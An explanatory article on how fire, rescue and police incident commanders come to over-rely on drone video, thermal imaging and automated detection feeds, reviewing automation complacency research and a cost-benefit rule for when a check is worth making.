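# Over-reliance on automated sensor information by emergency commanders: automation complacency and time pressure

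## What an incident commander sees through machines

An incident commander is the officer in charge of an emergency response, who sets the plan and is responsible for the crews' safety. Fire, rescue and police commanders increasingly work from feeds, which are live streams of images or readings from remote sensors. A feed may carry drone video, a thermal image of a roof, or a map on which software has already marked the hazards. Over-reliance means acting on this information with less checking than its error rate, the stakes and the available time warrant.

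Psychologists have studied over-reliance on automation since the early 1990s, mostly in pilots, air traffic controllers and students. They distinguish automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less than they should and so notice its failures late or never, from automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. Emergencies add time pressure, since the delay from a two-minute check may do more harm than the error it would catch. Commanders can also make the opposite mistake and ignore machine information that is good enough to act on.

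### The first minutes

The first officer to reach a burning building begins with a size-up, a quick survey of what is burning, where the fire is heading, who may be inside and what could injure the crews. The officer bases the plan on this survey. One crew might search the upper floor while another attacks the fire from the stairwell. If the roof looks ready to fall, everyone may stay outside and protect the house next door. The commander gives orders, mostly by radio, and revises them as crews report back and the fire behaves unexpectedly. Experienced officers often reach the first plan by recognising a familiar kind of fire, without comparing options.

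Traditionally the commander has done all this from direct cues. The colour, volume and speed of the smoke hint at where the fire is and how much air it has. Cracking timber, a roar behind a door, someone shouting from a window and heat on an officer's face each change the plan. Crews inside report how hot the hallway is and whether the floor feels soft. These cues are patchy because smoke hides its source, one person can stand on only one side of a building at a time, and a crew working hard may stay silent for minutes. But the commander knows roughly where each cue came from and can often check one against another, as when heavy smoke at the eaves contradicts a report of a small fire in the kitchen.

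Under the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) *Control measure* on situational awareness, which is guidance for UK fire services, commanders gather information, work out what it means and anticipate how the incident will develop. This gives them situation awareness, which is a perception and understanding of the incident and an expectation of what comes next. The situational picture is the account they then act on, covering what is happening, where, and how fast it is changing. NFCC lists drones, closed-circuit television, inspection cameras and robots as sources of information, alongside witnesses, crews and building plans. It tells commanders to assess the accuracy of information from every source, and confirm it where possible, before using it in a decision. This is harder than it sounds with a feed from a machine, because the commander can't see much of the processing.

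### From the sensor to the screen

Suppose a drone hovers near a warehouse fire and its thermal camera picks up a warm shape beside the loading dock, on the side of the building the commander cannot see. The image passes through several steps before it reaches a tablet at the command post.

A camera records only what lies within its field of view, at its own resolution and in its own band of wavelengths, and a person or a machine has to point it. According to London Fire Brigade's *Drones*, at least two people operate each of the brigade's aircraft, a pilot and a camera operator. The mountaintop cameras that watch for wildfires in California are pointed automatically. Each turns a full circle every two minutes and takes 12 photographs per turn, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*, so on a routine sweep it photographs any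 one ridge once every two minutes.

Next the camera's electronics turn the measurements into a picture. In an ordinary video camera, automatic exposure sets the brightness for the whole frame, so bright flames can push everything around them towards black. A thermal camera's pixels measure infrared radiation, not colour. Software converts each measurement into an apparent temperature, using an assumption about how strongly the surface emits infrared, and then assigns it a colour or a shade of grey. Many thermal cameras keep rescaling the palette to the hottest and coldest things in view, so white may stand for 60°C in one view and 400°C in the next. Whether the shape at the loading dock stands out therefore depends partly on what else is in the frame.

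The radio link usually cannot carry everything the sensor produces, so an encoder discards fine detail and sends mainly what has changed since the previous frame. When the signal weakens, the system lowers the resolution or the frame rate, or the picture freezes. The picture arrives with some delay even when the link is good.

Object detection may come next. Software trained on labelled images scores each candidate region by how closely it resembles a person, a vehicle or smoke, and draws a box only where the score passes a threshold that someone set beforehand. *Can AI fight wildfires* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) includes one such frame, with a red box around an anomaly on Mount Laguna in San Diego County. Both the box and the absence of boxes elsewhere in the frame are inferences.

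Software places the shape on a map by combining the drone's position and height, the camera's angle and a model of the ground. If the drone is 100 metres up and the camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, the centre of the picture is about 173 metres ahead on flat ground. If the true angle is 28 degrees, the centre is about 188 metres ahead. That two-degree error moves the shape about 15 metres, enough to put it on the wrong side of a wall.

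Software that merges data must also decide whether a warm shape from the drone and a caller's report of a man at the back door are one person or two. Merging sometimes makes a location more accurate. ALERTCalifornia, the University of California San Diego's wildfire camera network, has a detection tool that compares the angles of several cameras to verify a fire's location before sending an alert, according to Microsoft, which helped improve the tool.

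The last step is the display, where a neat icon may replace the blurred patch, the score and the age of the image, and whoever runs the screen picks which layers to show. In some services, a person also interprets the images for the crews. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) describes a police arrangement in which the remote pilot watches the video and tells the patrols what it shows, so the officers receive one person's reading of a processed image.

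### Four stages of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing an action, they used a ten-step scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Within the first stage, they distinguished highlighting, which leaves the rest of the raw data in view, from filtering, which removes it. This distinction matters for sensor feeds because a user cannot notice errors in data that has been filtered out.

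A video window that shows no advice can look like a direct view of the scene and still involve a good deal of automation. Setting the exposure, colouring thermal images and compressing video are automated steps in acquiring information, while drawing detection boxes, plotting map positions and merging reports are automated analysis.

Some systems go further. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues describe a NASA simulation in which ten licensed drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones over a wildfire. An assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100. Once the score reached 50, it also recommended a response, such as landing all the aircraft, and preselected that option on the screen. The pilot still had to execute the response, so this was automation of the third stage. In this small exploratory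 trial, the researchers detected no significant difference in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust between pilots working with and without the assistant.

Drone launches have reached the fourth stage. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from a technology evaluation centre for the US justice system, describes drones that take off and fly to an incident when an external sensor, such as a gunshot detector, triggers them. California's smoke detection software stops at the second stage. It sends a message to a dispatch centre, where staff verify it and decide whether to send engines.

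### How common this has become

"Drone as first responder" programmes keep drones on rooftops or in docking stations and launch them when an emergency call comes in, often so that the agency has video before any crew arrives. In January 2025, CJTTEC estimated that about 1,700 US police agencies used drones, but only several dozen had a first-responder programme. Federal records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group critical of police drones, show that between 2018 and April 2025 regulators granted 976 of the flight waivers these programmes need. Regulators simplified the procedure that month, and by February 2026 more than 1,000 further waivers had gone to police, fire and other public safety agencies. Many waiver holders have yet to launch anything, so the figures indicate interest rather than the number of active programmes.

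Carey's *Tenn. FD, PD launch 'Drone as First Responder' program* (2026) reports that a joint fire and police drone programme in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, flew about 120 missions between September and mid-November 2026. In May and June 2026, the Center for Public Safety Excellence (CPSE) surveyed the chiefs of fire departments accredited by its affiliated commission. Firehouse's *CSPE Center for Innovation Releases Fourth Strategic Scan* reports that the command decisions drone footage most often prompts are to raise or lower the alarm level, or to add, withdraw or reassign resources. In October, CPSE published a 32-page guide to starting a drone programme, according to FireRescue1's *CPSE releases implementation guide for drone as first responder programs* (2026).

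In a 2025 survey by Verizon, which sells communications services to emergency agencies, only 15% of first responders used drones or robots every day, but 48% expected to do so within five years (McNabb, 2025, *Nearly Half of First Responders Expect Daily Drone Use Within Five Years*). The use of artificial intelligence in fire operations appears to be at an even earlier stage. CPSE surveyed fire chiefs about it in July 2025, and the first recommendation in FireRescue1's *CPSE Center for Innovation publishes first Strategic Scan* is to pilot operational uses where the risk is low.

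Automatic smoke detection is the exception, since it is routine in California. *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*, in the Santa Barbara Independent, reports that ALERTCalifornia has more than 1,200 cameras and sends real-time alerts to all 21 emergency command centres of CAL FIRE, the state fire agency. In 2024 the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's territory, 636 of them before anyone had called 911. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection*, cites a later, higher count from CAL FIRE of about 3,600 incidents in a recent 12-month span, more than half of them flagged before a call. The two counts may define an incident differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

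### What commanders gain

Speed is the best documented benefit. Police drones in Brookhaven, Georgia, reached the scene first on 72% of more than 1,700 calls in 2024, with an average response time of 70 seconds, according to CJTTEC. FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026) reported that drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, can launch in as little as 20 seconds and that firefighters use them to assess a call before committing equipment. Early detection can also keep a wildfire small. At 2:33 on a July morning in 2025, a camera alert reported a fire near Auburn, east of Sacramento, that nobody had phoned in. CAL FIRE staff verified the alert and sent engines, and the crews stopped the fire within an area 30 feet square.

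A drone also shows the commander the roof and the far side of the building, which an officer on foot reaches late or not at all. It can collect information that someone would otherwise have to go dangerously close to get. London Fire Brigade, for example, uses thermal cameras to track the temperature of gas cylinders that might explode, assess how heat is spreading and find casualties in water.

Most of the published figures measure how soon a camera arrives or an alert goes out, not how many people or buildings that saved. The Brookhaven numbers also come from policing, where, as EFF points out, many drone flights answer low-risk calls such as complaints about loud music. The systems do save time, but as a result the feed may be the only view anyone has for the first minute or more, because no officer is on the ground yet to contradict it.

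### Misses, false alarms and reliability

An automatic detector makes an error when it fails to report something that is there (a miss) or reports something that is not (a false alarm). Its reliability is the share of all cases it gets right.

When the event a system looks for is rare, a high reliability figure is a poor guide to whether a given alert is real. Suppose smoke-detection software examines 1,000 photographs, 10 of which contain smoke. It flags 9 of the 10 but also flags 20 of the 990 clear ones, mostly because of fog and dust. It is right in 979 cases, a reliability of 97.9%, yet only 9 of the 29 alerts that reach the dispatcher, or 31%, are real. Software that never raised an alert would be useless but would have a reliability of 99%.

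Lowering the threshold for drawing a box reduces missed fires but increases false alarms. If the agency lowers it, the software might catch all 10 fires and raise 60 false alarms. Reliability would drop to 94%, but many fire chiefs would still prefer that setting, because checking a false alarm does less harm than letting a fire burn unseen until morning.

California's early figures were similar. In roughly the first two months of CAL FIRE's access to the software in 2023, it raised 128 alerts before any 911 call, and 77 of them (60%) were fires, the Los Angeles Times reported. Microsoft reports the 77 fires but omits the other 51 alerts. The software has since improved, but in 2025 it still could not always distinguish smoke from cloud or dust, and its makers had to train it to ignore steam from a geothermal field, according to Government Technology.

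No comparable figure exists for fires the software missed. The cameras did not pick up 5,885 of the 2024 wildfires, but that total combines software errors with fires that no camera could see, such as those at the bottom of canyons. False alarms are easier to count because staff check each alert, while nobody reviews the millions of photographs that triggered no alert.

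## When reliance becomes over-reliance

Commanders over-rely on automated sensor information when they verify it less than its error rate, the stakes and the available time warrant. Verifying means checking the information against a source that could show it to be wrong, such as a firefighter who walks round to the far side of the building. Acting on a sensor feed without checking it may be the right decision, because the feed is usually accurate and the fire grows during a check. Relying heavily on a feed is therefore not necessarily over-reliance, even if the feed later proves wrong.

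The opposite error, under-reliance, means ignoring sound information or checking it more than necessary. In *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". They used "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job with too little thought for the people who must work with the automation.

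### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a machine, while reliance is acting on its output, and either can occur without the other. A commander may distrust a thermal camera but still act on its image because nothing else shows the roof, or may trust the camera and still send someone to look.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials on a desktop simulation, handling system monitoring, communications, target tracking and resource management at the same time. They could hand any of these jobs to the automation at any time, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% accurate in half the trials and 90% accurate in the rest. The aviators rated their general readiness to trust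 technology before the trials and their trust in this automation after each one.

Aviators who were more willing to trust technology in general also reported more trust in this automation. But neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they handed over a job unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt. The type of job made a large difference. Aviators handed over resource management unprompted in 59 of 68 trials, but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Reliability had no detectable effect on use, even though the automation made three times as many errors at the lower reliability setting.

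With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. It also recorded how long the automation was on, which doesn't show whether anyone was checking it. Heavier use went with better scores, by about one point for every extra 10% of the time the automation was on, so much of this reliance was probably sensible. The study's introduction equates complacency with too much trust, which is hard to reconcile with its results.

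Trust ratings were just as uninformative in an experiment on automatic alerts. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some background in AI to audit 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was wrong on six of them. One group saw only its verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about the same evidence. Average trust was almost identical with the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23). But when the software was wrong, people who had begun with the right answer kept it an average of 57% of the time with verdicts alone, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot.

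Nguyen and colleagues cautiously treat the 11% as a sign of the risk of over-reliance. Whether these people deferred too much depends on how much they would have gained from further checking, which this measure does not capture. A person who accepted every verdict without thinking would have scored zero on it and still been right on 14 of 20 alerts, or 70%. The group with verdicts alone kept its own answers most often and was right 62% of the time, compared with 74% for the group with the dashboard and 71% for the group with the chatbot.

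### Objections to "complacency"

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related objection to research on complacency. They argued that attention is limited, so watching one thing means neglecting others. Because a reliable system seldom fails, most checks reveal nothing new, and it is rational to check it rarely and attend to other things. But anyone who checks rarely, however sensibly, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A missed failure alone therefore does not prove poor monitoring. To prove that, an investigator needs a standard for how often the person should have looked, and evidence that the person fell short of it. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design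 may be at fault.

This is a good argument against inferring complacency from an accident, but it doesn't show that people never check too little. How often people should check also depends on the stakes, not only on how rare failures are. Parachutes seldom fail, but skydivers still inspect them before every jump. Even when the stakes are fixed, reliability may not determine how often to look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a calculation of the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation, and the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. By that standard, participants in an earlier experiment who had constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

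Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, called complacency a folk model, meaning an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. In their view, it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argued that no observation could refute it and that people readily apply it outside its original scope. They wanted researchers to study what people do and put less weight on inferred states of mind.

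Accident records give some support to this worry. According to Aerossurance, British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track worker accidents and incidents they examined, going back to 2005. In one near miss, near Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back along the line after lunch with trains still running. They had made the walk safely earlier that day and assumed it would be safe again. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor, but calling it complacency adds little to the explanation that their earlier walk had been safe.

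In a 2008 reply to the critics, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust as falsifiable concepts that help to predict how people perform with complex systems. Complacency is not on that list, but it can yield claims that an experiment could contradict. For example, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from a review of experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

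The dispute continues. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) describes the 2004 critique, as it applies to situation awareness, as "thoroughly debunked". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The Ironies of 'Human Factors'*, still argue that their field treats human variability as a defect even though systems depend on it to work. They also recall the irony, described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, that organisations automate a job because a machine does it more reliably or cheaply than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

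As the critics argue, an accident is weak evidence about someone's state of mind. But over-reliance means checking too little, so an observer can identify it without guessing what the commander felt. The observer does need a standard for how much checking is enough, of the kind Moray and Inagaki asked for.

### When a check is worth making

Ordinary expected-value reasoning supplies one. A check is worth making when:

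(chance the picture is wrong) × (chance the check reveals it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the delay

The warehouse fire can illustrate this with invented numbers. The map shows nobody at the loading dock, and the commander is about to order an attack that would drive heat and smoke towards it. The chance that the map is wrong and someone is there is 0.02. A firefighter sent round the building would have a 0.8 chance of discovering the mistake in time, which would avoid 100 units of harm. The check would therefore avoid an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 units of harm. The commander should check if the fire is burning slowly and the delay would add 1 unit of harm, but should act on the map if the fire is moving towards a crew on the stairs and the delay would add 3.

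Suppose the harm from the delay is 3, the commander skips the check, and someone turns out to be at the dock. In this example, the map is wrong in 1 of 50 such decisions. The result may be terrible, but relying on the map was reasonable. Now suppose the harm from the delay is only 1 and the commander still skips the check. The commander over-relies every time, but usually nobody notices because the map is right and nothing goes wrong. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find both kinds of decision and cannot tell them apart by their outcomes.

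Whether a commander checks the machine also depends on how likely they think it is to be wrong. A commander who puts the chance of error at 0.005 will value the same check at 0.4 and wrongly skip it when the loss from delay is 1. One who puts the chance at 0.05 will value the check at 4 and make it even when the loss from delay is 3, which is under-reliance. Neither is necessarily careless. If a supplier quoted the 0.005, the first commander reasoned correctly from a bad figure. That commander still over-relied, because the true error rate warranted a check, but much of the responsibility lies with the supplier.

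In a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the label "complacency" with a similar distinction between people who fail to perceive a risk and people who perceive it and accept it. Better information about the machine's errors could help the first group, but it would do little for a commander who knows the error rate and cares less about the loss.

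Delay does more harm under time pressure, so commanders are justified in doing somewhat less checking. For example, a commander might have three separate checks available, with benefits of 4, 1.6 and 0.7 units. At a slow fire, where the delay from each check does 0.5 units of harm, the commander should make all three. At a faster fire, where each delay does 1 unit of harm, the commander should skip the check with a benefit of 0.7, but skipping the 1.6 check as well would be over-reliance. So an experiment in which people check less under a deadline doesn't by itself show that they over-rely.

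The rule is crude, partly because it assumes that a check never casts doubt on a correct picture. If the firefighter wrongly reports a casualty one time in 20, and the needless change of plan means a loss of 10 units, the value of the check falls from 1.6 to about 1.1. Repeated checks also lose value quickly. After one check finds nothing wrong, the chance of error drops from 0.02 to about 0.004, and a second, equally good and independent check is worth only about 0.3. No commander will do this arithmetic at a fire, but it can help a service decide beforehand which checks to require, and help someone judge afterwards whether a commander checked enough.

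### What is hard to know in practice

Commanders need to know a sensor's error rate for the type of incident they are facing, with similar smoke, at a similar time of night and from a similar camera angle. An overall reliability figure averages over easy and hard cases. It may also be incomplete, because agencies can count false alarms much more easily than misses, as with California's smoke cameras.

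Personal experience is a poor guide to how often a feed is wrong. If the true chance of error is 0.02 and errors occur independently, a commander who has used the feed 30 times has a 55% chance of never having met one, and might then believe the feed is nearly perfect. In the warehouse example, if a delay counts as a loss of 1 unit, the check stops being worthwhile once the chance of error falls below 0.0125. To be 95% confident that the chance is that low, a service would need about 240 comparable uses without an error. That is twice the number of missions that the Gatlinburg drones flew, on calls of all kinds, between September and mid-November 2026. The count also assumes that somebody would have discovered every error, which is doubtful when the camera has missed a person.

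Commanders also can't easily tell whether a check is independent of the picture. Looking again through the same thermal camera does little good if a wall is hiding the casualty. If a second look would reveal only one such error in ten, it is worth 0.2 units rather than 1.6. Some checks only appear to come from another source. A dispatcher may confirm that the dock is clear by reading the same map, or a crew may radio in what it has just seen on its own tablet. The commander then hears two reports that agree and may not realise that both came from one camera. Even the firefighter's check is only partly independent, because stacked pallets could hide a casualty from both the firefighter and the drone. But the firefighter can walk behind the pallets, shout and listen for an answer.

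## Automation complacency: checking less because the machine usually works

A commander may know which checks a sensor feed needs and still stop making them after the feed has been right for many incidents in a row. Psychologists have repeatedly produced this automation complacency in simulators and have a fairly clear idea of the conditions that cause it.

### From incident reports to a definition

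In April 1976, NASA began collecting reports of aviation incidents and hazards. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, described the first three months, when NASA received 1,464 reports. They used "complacency" to mean self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant and is based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". They also planned further studies of the human problems that came with automation, in aircraft and on the ground.

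Self-satisfaction is hard to observe, so experimenters define complacency by what people do. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, their definitions generally require that a person is responsible for monitoring an automated system, monitors it less than some standard calls for, and visibly performs worse as a result.

### The engine monitor

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of automation complacency in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people, divided between two experiments, completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer.

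In one experiment, participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target, moved fuel between tanks to hold the right levels, and watched the engine gauges. An automatic routine also monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine detected only 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those with the varying routine. The difference became clear after about 20 minutes.

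The 33% figure combines both constant routines, including the one that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. People can stop watching even a mediocre machine, at least if its reliability stays constant. Changes in reliability seem to have kept the other group alert.

In the other experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure whether the routine's reliability was constant or varied. They could therefore read the gauges and recognize a failure, but they missed failures when they also had other tasks to do.

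Even the better routine in this study missed a malfunction about every five minutes, far more often than most working automation fails. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used a routine that failed only once in a session. About half the participants missed that failure when they were also doing other tasks.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and his co-authors concluded that people actively shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, rather than losing focus through boredom. The marker wanders as soon as the participant neglects the joystick, whereas the engine gauges usually need no intervention, so time spent on the joystick has an obvious benefit.

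Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, presented a model that predicts where people look from four quantities:

likelihood of looking at a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly the display catches the eye, and effort is the work of turning to it from where the person is looking. Expectancy is how often something new appears there. Value is the importance of the task the display serves.

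In this model, a tablet on which detection software marks casualties has little salience while no boxes appear. Looking at it means turning away from the crews and the radio log, and after twenty quiet incidents the commander expects nothing new. Only the value term is high. Wickens points out that people rarely look at a display off to one side that seldom changes, even if they consider it valuable. The model predicts behaviour without setting a standard for it, so it does not settle the objection that looking rarely at a dependable machine can be rational.

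Eye-tracking data from professionals support the attention account. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of a future system in which controllers and pilots share decisions. A computer aid warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it. The controllers who missed this conflict with the aid had looked less at the radar display, where it was visible.

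People can monitor a display poorly even when it is placed where they are already looking. In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997), Duley and colleagues laid the automated engine display directly over the manual tracking task. Participants could hardly avoid looking at the gauges, yet they still monitored them poorly. So a tablet mounted at eye level, or thermal images projected inside a helmet visor, would make the information quicker to look at but wouldn't guarantee that the user takes it in.

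*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports automation complacency in both novices and experts, including pilots, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

### A test that found little

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, looked for complacency four years before the engine-monitor study and found little of it. Forty students each spent two hours at a simulated radar screen showing 16 aircraft on two flight paths. They had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half had an aid that pointed out such pairs, and were warned that it would occasionally miss one. It missed two for each person, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

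The students with the aid detected 35 (87.5%) of the 40 pairs it missed, and those without an aid detected 36 (90%) of the same 40. With so few events, the researchers could have overlooked a modest effect, but probably not one as large as the gap between 33% and 82%.

This is probably because the students had little to do except monitor, as in the experiment where people watched only the engine gauges. Their other duty, spotting altitude readings that turned into three Xs, may even have helped, because it gave both groups a reason to keep scanning the figures that would reveal a conflict.

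The aid's one drawback was that students who had it took an average of 28 seconds to find the early conflict it missed, compared with 14 seconds for those without it. Near the end of the session the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Checks made against checks needed

All of these studies measure missed or late detections, so they don't provide the standard Moray and Inagaki called for, of how much people should check. Researchers in Berlin responded to that demand by counting how often people checked.

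Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, describe a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, an automated aid usually raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The participant could confirm the diagnosis by opening readings of tank levels and gas flows. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the computer's log showed exactly what each person had looked at. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings would confirm each diagnosis and calculated a score:

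verification score = relevant readings opened ÷ relevant readings needed

A score of 1 means a complete check, and 0 means that the person accepted the diagnosis without looking at anything relevant.

In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, the aid gave some of the 24 participants wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest were only told that it could fail. Everyone checked less than the standard required, but those who had seen wrong diagnoses came closer to it. But they were no more watchful than the others while the aid was silent.

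Bahner and colleagues then reversed the arrangement by having the aid miss faults in training rather than give wrong diagnoses. They had usable data from 23 engineering students. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. Before a fault, when the aid reported nothing wrong, students who had experienced missed faults opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only received a warning. But both groups were equally lax about confirming diagnoses, with an average score of 0.60.

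People therefore seem to learn about the particular kind of machine error they have experienced. A commander who once sent a crew to a casualty that turned out to be a warm generator may check detection boxes more carefully but still trust an empty screen. This suggests that knowing a commander has seen the system fail is not reassuring enough without knowing how it failed.

These experiments set a strict standard, a complete check every time, however much time or effort it takes. A score of 0.60 would not always amount to over-reliance at a fire, where the last reading might take ten minutes to obtain. It is a fair criticism in the simulation, because the readings were a click away, the experimenters had told everyone to cross-check, and the other duties were light (one log entry a minute and an occasional click on a symbol). The incomplete checking also had consequences, as students who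 later followed a wrong diagnosis had averaged 0.49 on the earlier faults, compared with 0.89 for those who caught it.

### Is the first failure the worst?

Many researchers expect people to handle a machine's first failure worse than any later one, because nothing has prepared them for it. Wickens adds that people may struggle to understand what has gone wrong, or may have lost the skill to do the job by hand. A poor response to a first failure can therefore have causes other than complacency.

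The first time the aid missed a fault in the main test, 80% of the Berlin students who had only received a warning failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. After experiencing one miss, the warned students did about as well as the trained ones. The groups had about a dozen people each, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a fall from 80% to 22% is hard to dismiss.

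The radar experiment is weaker support than it first appears. The gap between the groups closed by the end of the session mainly because the students without an aid had slowed from 14 seconds to 24, while those with the aid had barely improved. Nobody in either group missed the early conflict, and all nine missed conflicts came in the last half-hour, when the students were more tired and bored.

The engine-monitor results are also hard to reconcile with a strong first-failure effect, since the constant routine failed repeatedly and people still missed two thirds of its failures. This may be because people learn from a failure only if they find out about it. In the Berlin simulation, a missed fault soon pushed the oxygen or pressure out of range, but a commander whose drone fails to detect a casualty may not hear about it until the next day.

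In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had participants diagnose faults in a simulated process with an aid that was perfect for several trials, then either gave no advice or gave wrong advice. Participants who got no advice took longer and were modestly less accurate, which the researchers attributed to complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, through automation bias. The experiment covered only the first failure, so it is not evidence that people would handle a later one better. An aid that stops giving advice may also be easier to notice than a detector that wrongly shows an empty yard, because the display looks the same when the yard really is empty.

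The amount of work the machine has taken over may matter too. In an experiment Wickens describes, people moved a simulated robot arm after several hours of practice with perfect automation. On the seventh trial, wrong coordinates directed the arm into a table, and the hazard warning also failed. People who steered by hand along a computer-drawn guidance line did almost as well as those with no automation, but people who had left the steering to an autopilot did considerably worse.

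In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared three versions of the life-support aid: one that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, and one that carried them out on approval. Complacency appeared with all three, and they found no sign that it depended on how much the aid did. Commanders may therefore become complacent even with feeds that mostly supply information and leave the decision to them.

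### How dependence grows

People usually check a new machine at first and gradually stop. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, followed 41 students through 100 ten-second trials with a simulated surveillance drone. The students had to keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while looking for human figures in four photographs. They could see the display for only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". It was right in 80 of the 100 trials, but nobody told the students that.

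The students accepted a "safe" verdict without looking at the photographs 44% of the time in the first 25 trials and 65% of the time in the last 25. For "danger" verdicts, the rate rose from 29% to 54%. The students differed widely, however. By the end, 20 of the 41 accepted "safe" verdicts unchecked more than 90% of the time. With "danger" verdicts, about 15 students nearly always skipped the check and about as many nearly always made it.

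Much of this was probably reasonable. The students' joystick scores rose from 156 to 202 out of a possible 250 points per quarter of the experiment, while their photograph scores stayed close to 100 out of 125. A student who always obeyed the aid instantly would also have scored about 100 on the photographs, because the aid was right 80% of the time. Checking the aid therefore added very little to the students' photograph scores and lowered their joystick scores.

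That was reasonable because the students lost at most five points for overlooking a person. If people form the same habit in training exercises or on routine calls, where errors also have minor consequences, they may carry it into an incident where someone's life depends on the check. The students also received feedback after every trial, so they could learn how often the aid was wrong, which drone crews often can't do. In a somewhat longer experiment with the life-support simulation, Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than good experience did. This should make dependence grow more slowly when people discover the errors.

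### From the simulator to the command post

None of these participants was an incident commander, so any application to the fireground is an inference from the conditions, several of which match. A commander has many competing jobs, and most of them draw attention more strongly than a feed does. A crew calling for water expects an answer within seconds, but nothing prompts the commander to check a map that has wrongly left out a casualty. The feed is usually sound, and its failures are rare enough for a commander to work for months without noticing one.

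The timing matches less well. In the engine-monitor study, the effect took about 20 minutes to become clear, long after the first decisions at a house fire. A wildfire or a prolonged search is closer to the experiment. Complacency could still affect the opening minutes if commanders bring it from earlier incidents. That is plausible, but these experiments followed people for hours rather than months.

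The participants could also have discovered the failures, because the faulty engine gauge, the two aircraft at the same altitude and the falling tank level were all visible to anyone who looked. At a real incident, smoke or a wall may hide what the camera missed, and a commander who had no means of checking was not complacent. Checking is also not always the commander's job. Participants knew they were the backup for the automation, whereas a fire service may never have told anyone to back up its detection software.

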